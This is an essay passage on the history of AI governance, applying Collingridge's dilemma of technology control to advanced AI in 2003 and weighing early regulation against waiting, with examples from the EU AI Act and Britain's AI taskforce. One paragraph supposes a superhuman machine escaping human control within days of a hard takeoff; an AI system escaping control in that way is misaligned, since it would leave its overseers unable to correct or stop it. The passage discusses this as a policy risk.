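A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, sorts dangers by how well societies have managed them. Regulators have tended to do well when the research itself is dangerous, as AI research would be if an experiment set off a hard takeoff. They have struggled with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a fair description of AI. In 2003 advanced AI belonged in both groups, and its vague definition made it hard for regulators to catch the danger at the research stage.

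### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why societies so often regulate too late. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know what those effects will be while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

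Collingridge's example was the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars in 1908, but nobody could have predicted their effect on air quality. Later everyone could see the pollution, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

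In 2003, general AI had no customers and only a few dozen people were working towards it, so a government could have redirected the field for less than the price of a fighter jet. But the government would not have known which direction to choose. The best-known projects relied on hand-written logic, evolved circuits and other designs that did not lead to today's systems. In the 2020s, officials can test models for dangerous behaviour, but investors, armies and millions of users depend on the companies that make them.

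A hard takeoff would make the dilemma worse. Collingridge assumed that controlling a technology late was expensive, as it is with cars. If a superhuman machine escaped control within days, regaining control might be impossible.

He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it, both at little cost. He also advised keeping several technical options open, to avoid depending on one. A government following this advice in 2003 would have avoided approving a single design for AI. It might have funded several approaches and checked regularly whether any was becoming dangerous.

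Croy found a gap in this argument. Flexibility costs money, and someone who cannot predict any of a technology's harms cannot know how much flexibility to pay for. He argued that prediction comes in degrees. Nobody in 1990 could foresee everything about electric cars, but people could predict far more about them than anyone in 1908 could about cars.

In 2003, nobody could say which AI program would become intelligent, but Hibbard and Yudkowsky, who agreed on little else, both thought the largest computers were the most dangerous. That was enough to justify keeping a list of such computers, but probably not banning anything.

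### Was it right to wait?

There is a good case that doing nothing was correct. None of the small projects of 2003 built a dangerous machine, so stopping them would have prevented no harm. Rules would have reflected what people then believed about AI, and Yudkowsky had reason to expect lawmakers to choose badly. Mistaken rules can also last a long time. In 1986, when storing data was expensive, Congress assumed that people had largely abandoned any email left on a company's server for over 180 days, and let the police obtain it without a full warrant. The rule was still in the statute decades later, when people kept their email for life.

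Regulators can update numerical limits more easily than ideas. The Commerce Department raised its export limit on computers 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, but no agency could have fixed Hibbard's happiness rule by changing a number.

The usual reply is that institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026. The original draft said very little about such models, which supports the argument against writing rules early. But legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add the missing rules without starting again.

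Expertise also takes time to develop. Brundage says discussion of AI's effects on society began to grow rapidly around 2012, when deep learning took off. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later review of research on governing AI, covers licensing, control of the chip supply and many other options, and estimates that it captures at most 70 per cent of the work. An official looking for such research in 2003 would have found a few essays, some chapters and mailing list archives.

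Governments can sometimes move faster. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, gave it £100 million, and was testing companies' models within about a year. But the companies took part voluntarily, and obtaining legal powers over unwilling ones takes much longer than the months Britain spent hiring experts.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the case for waiting works best against rules on how to design an AI, while the reply mainly supports training people who could write such rules later. In 2003 the US government could have paid five specialists to follow the field, keep a list of the largest computers and draft possible laws. At $1 million a year, this would have cost about 0.14 per cent of its nanotechnology budget.

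A five-person office for regulating advanced AI research might not have survived. Congress had closed its own Office of Technology Assessment to save $22 million a year, and an office with nothing to regulate would have been easier to close. In 2009, the AAAI's sceptical panel of leading researchers would have given Congress another reason to close it.
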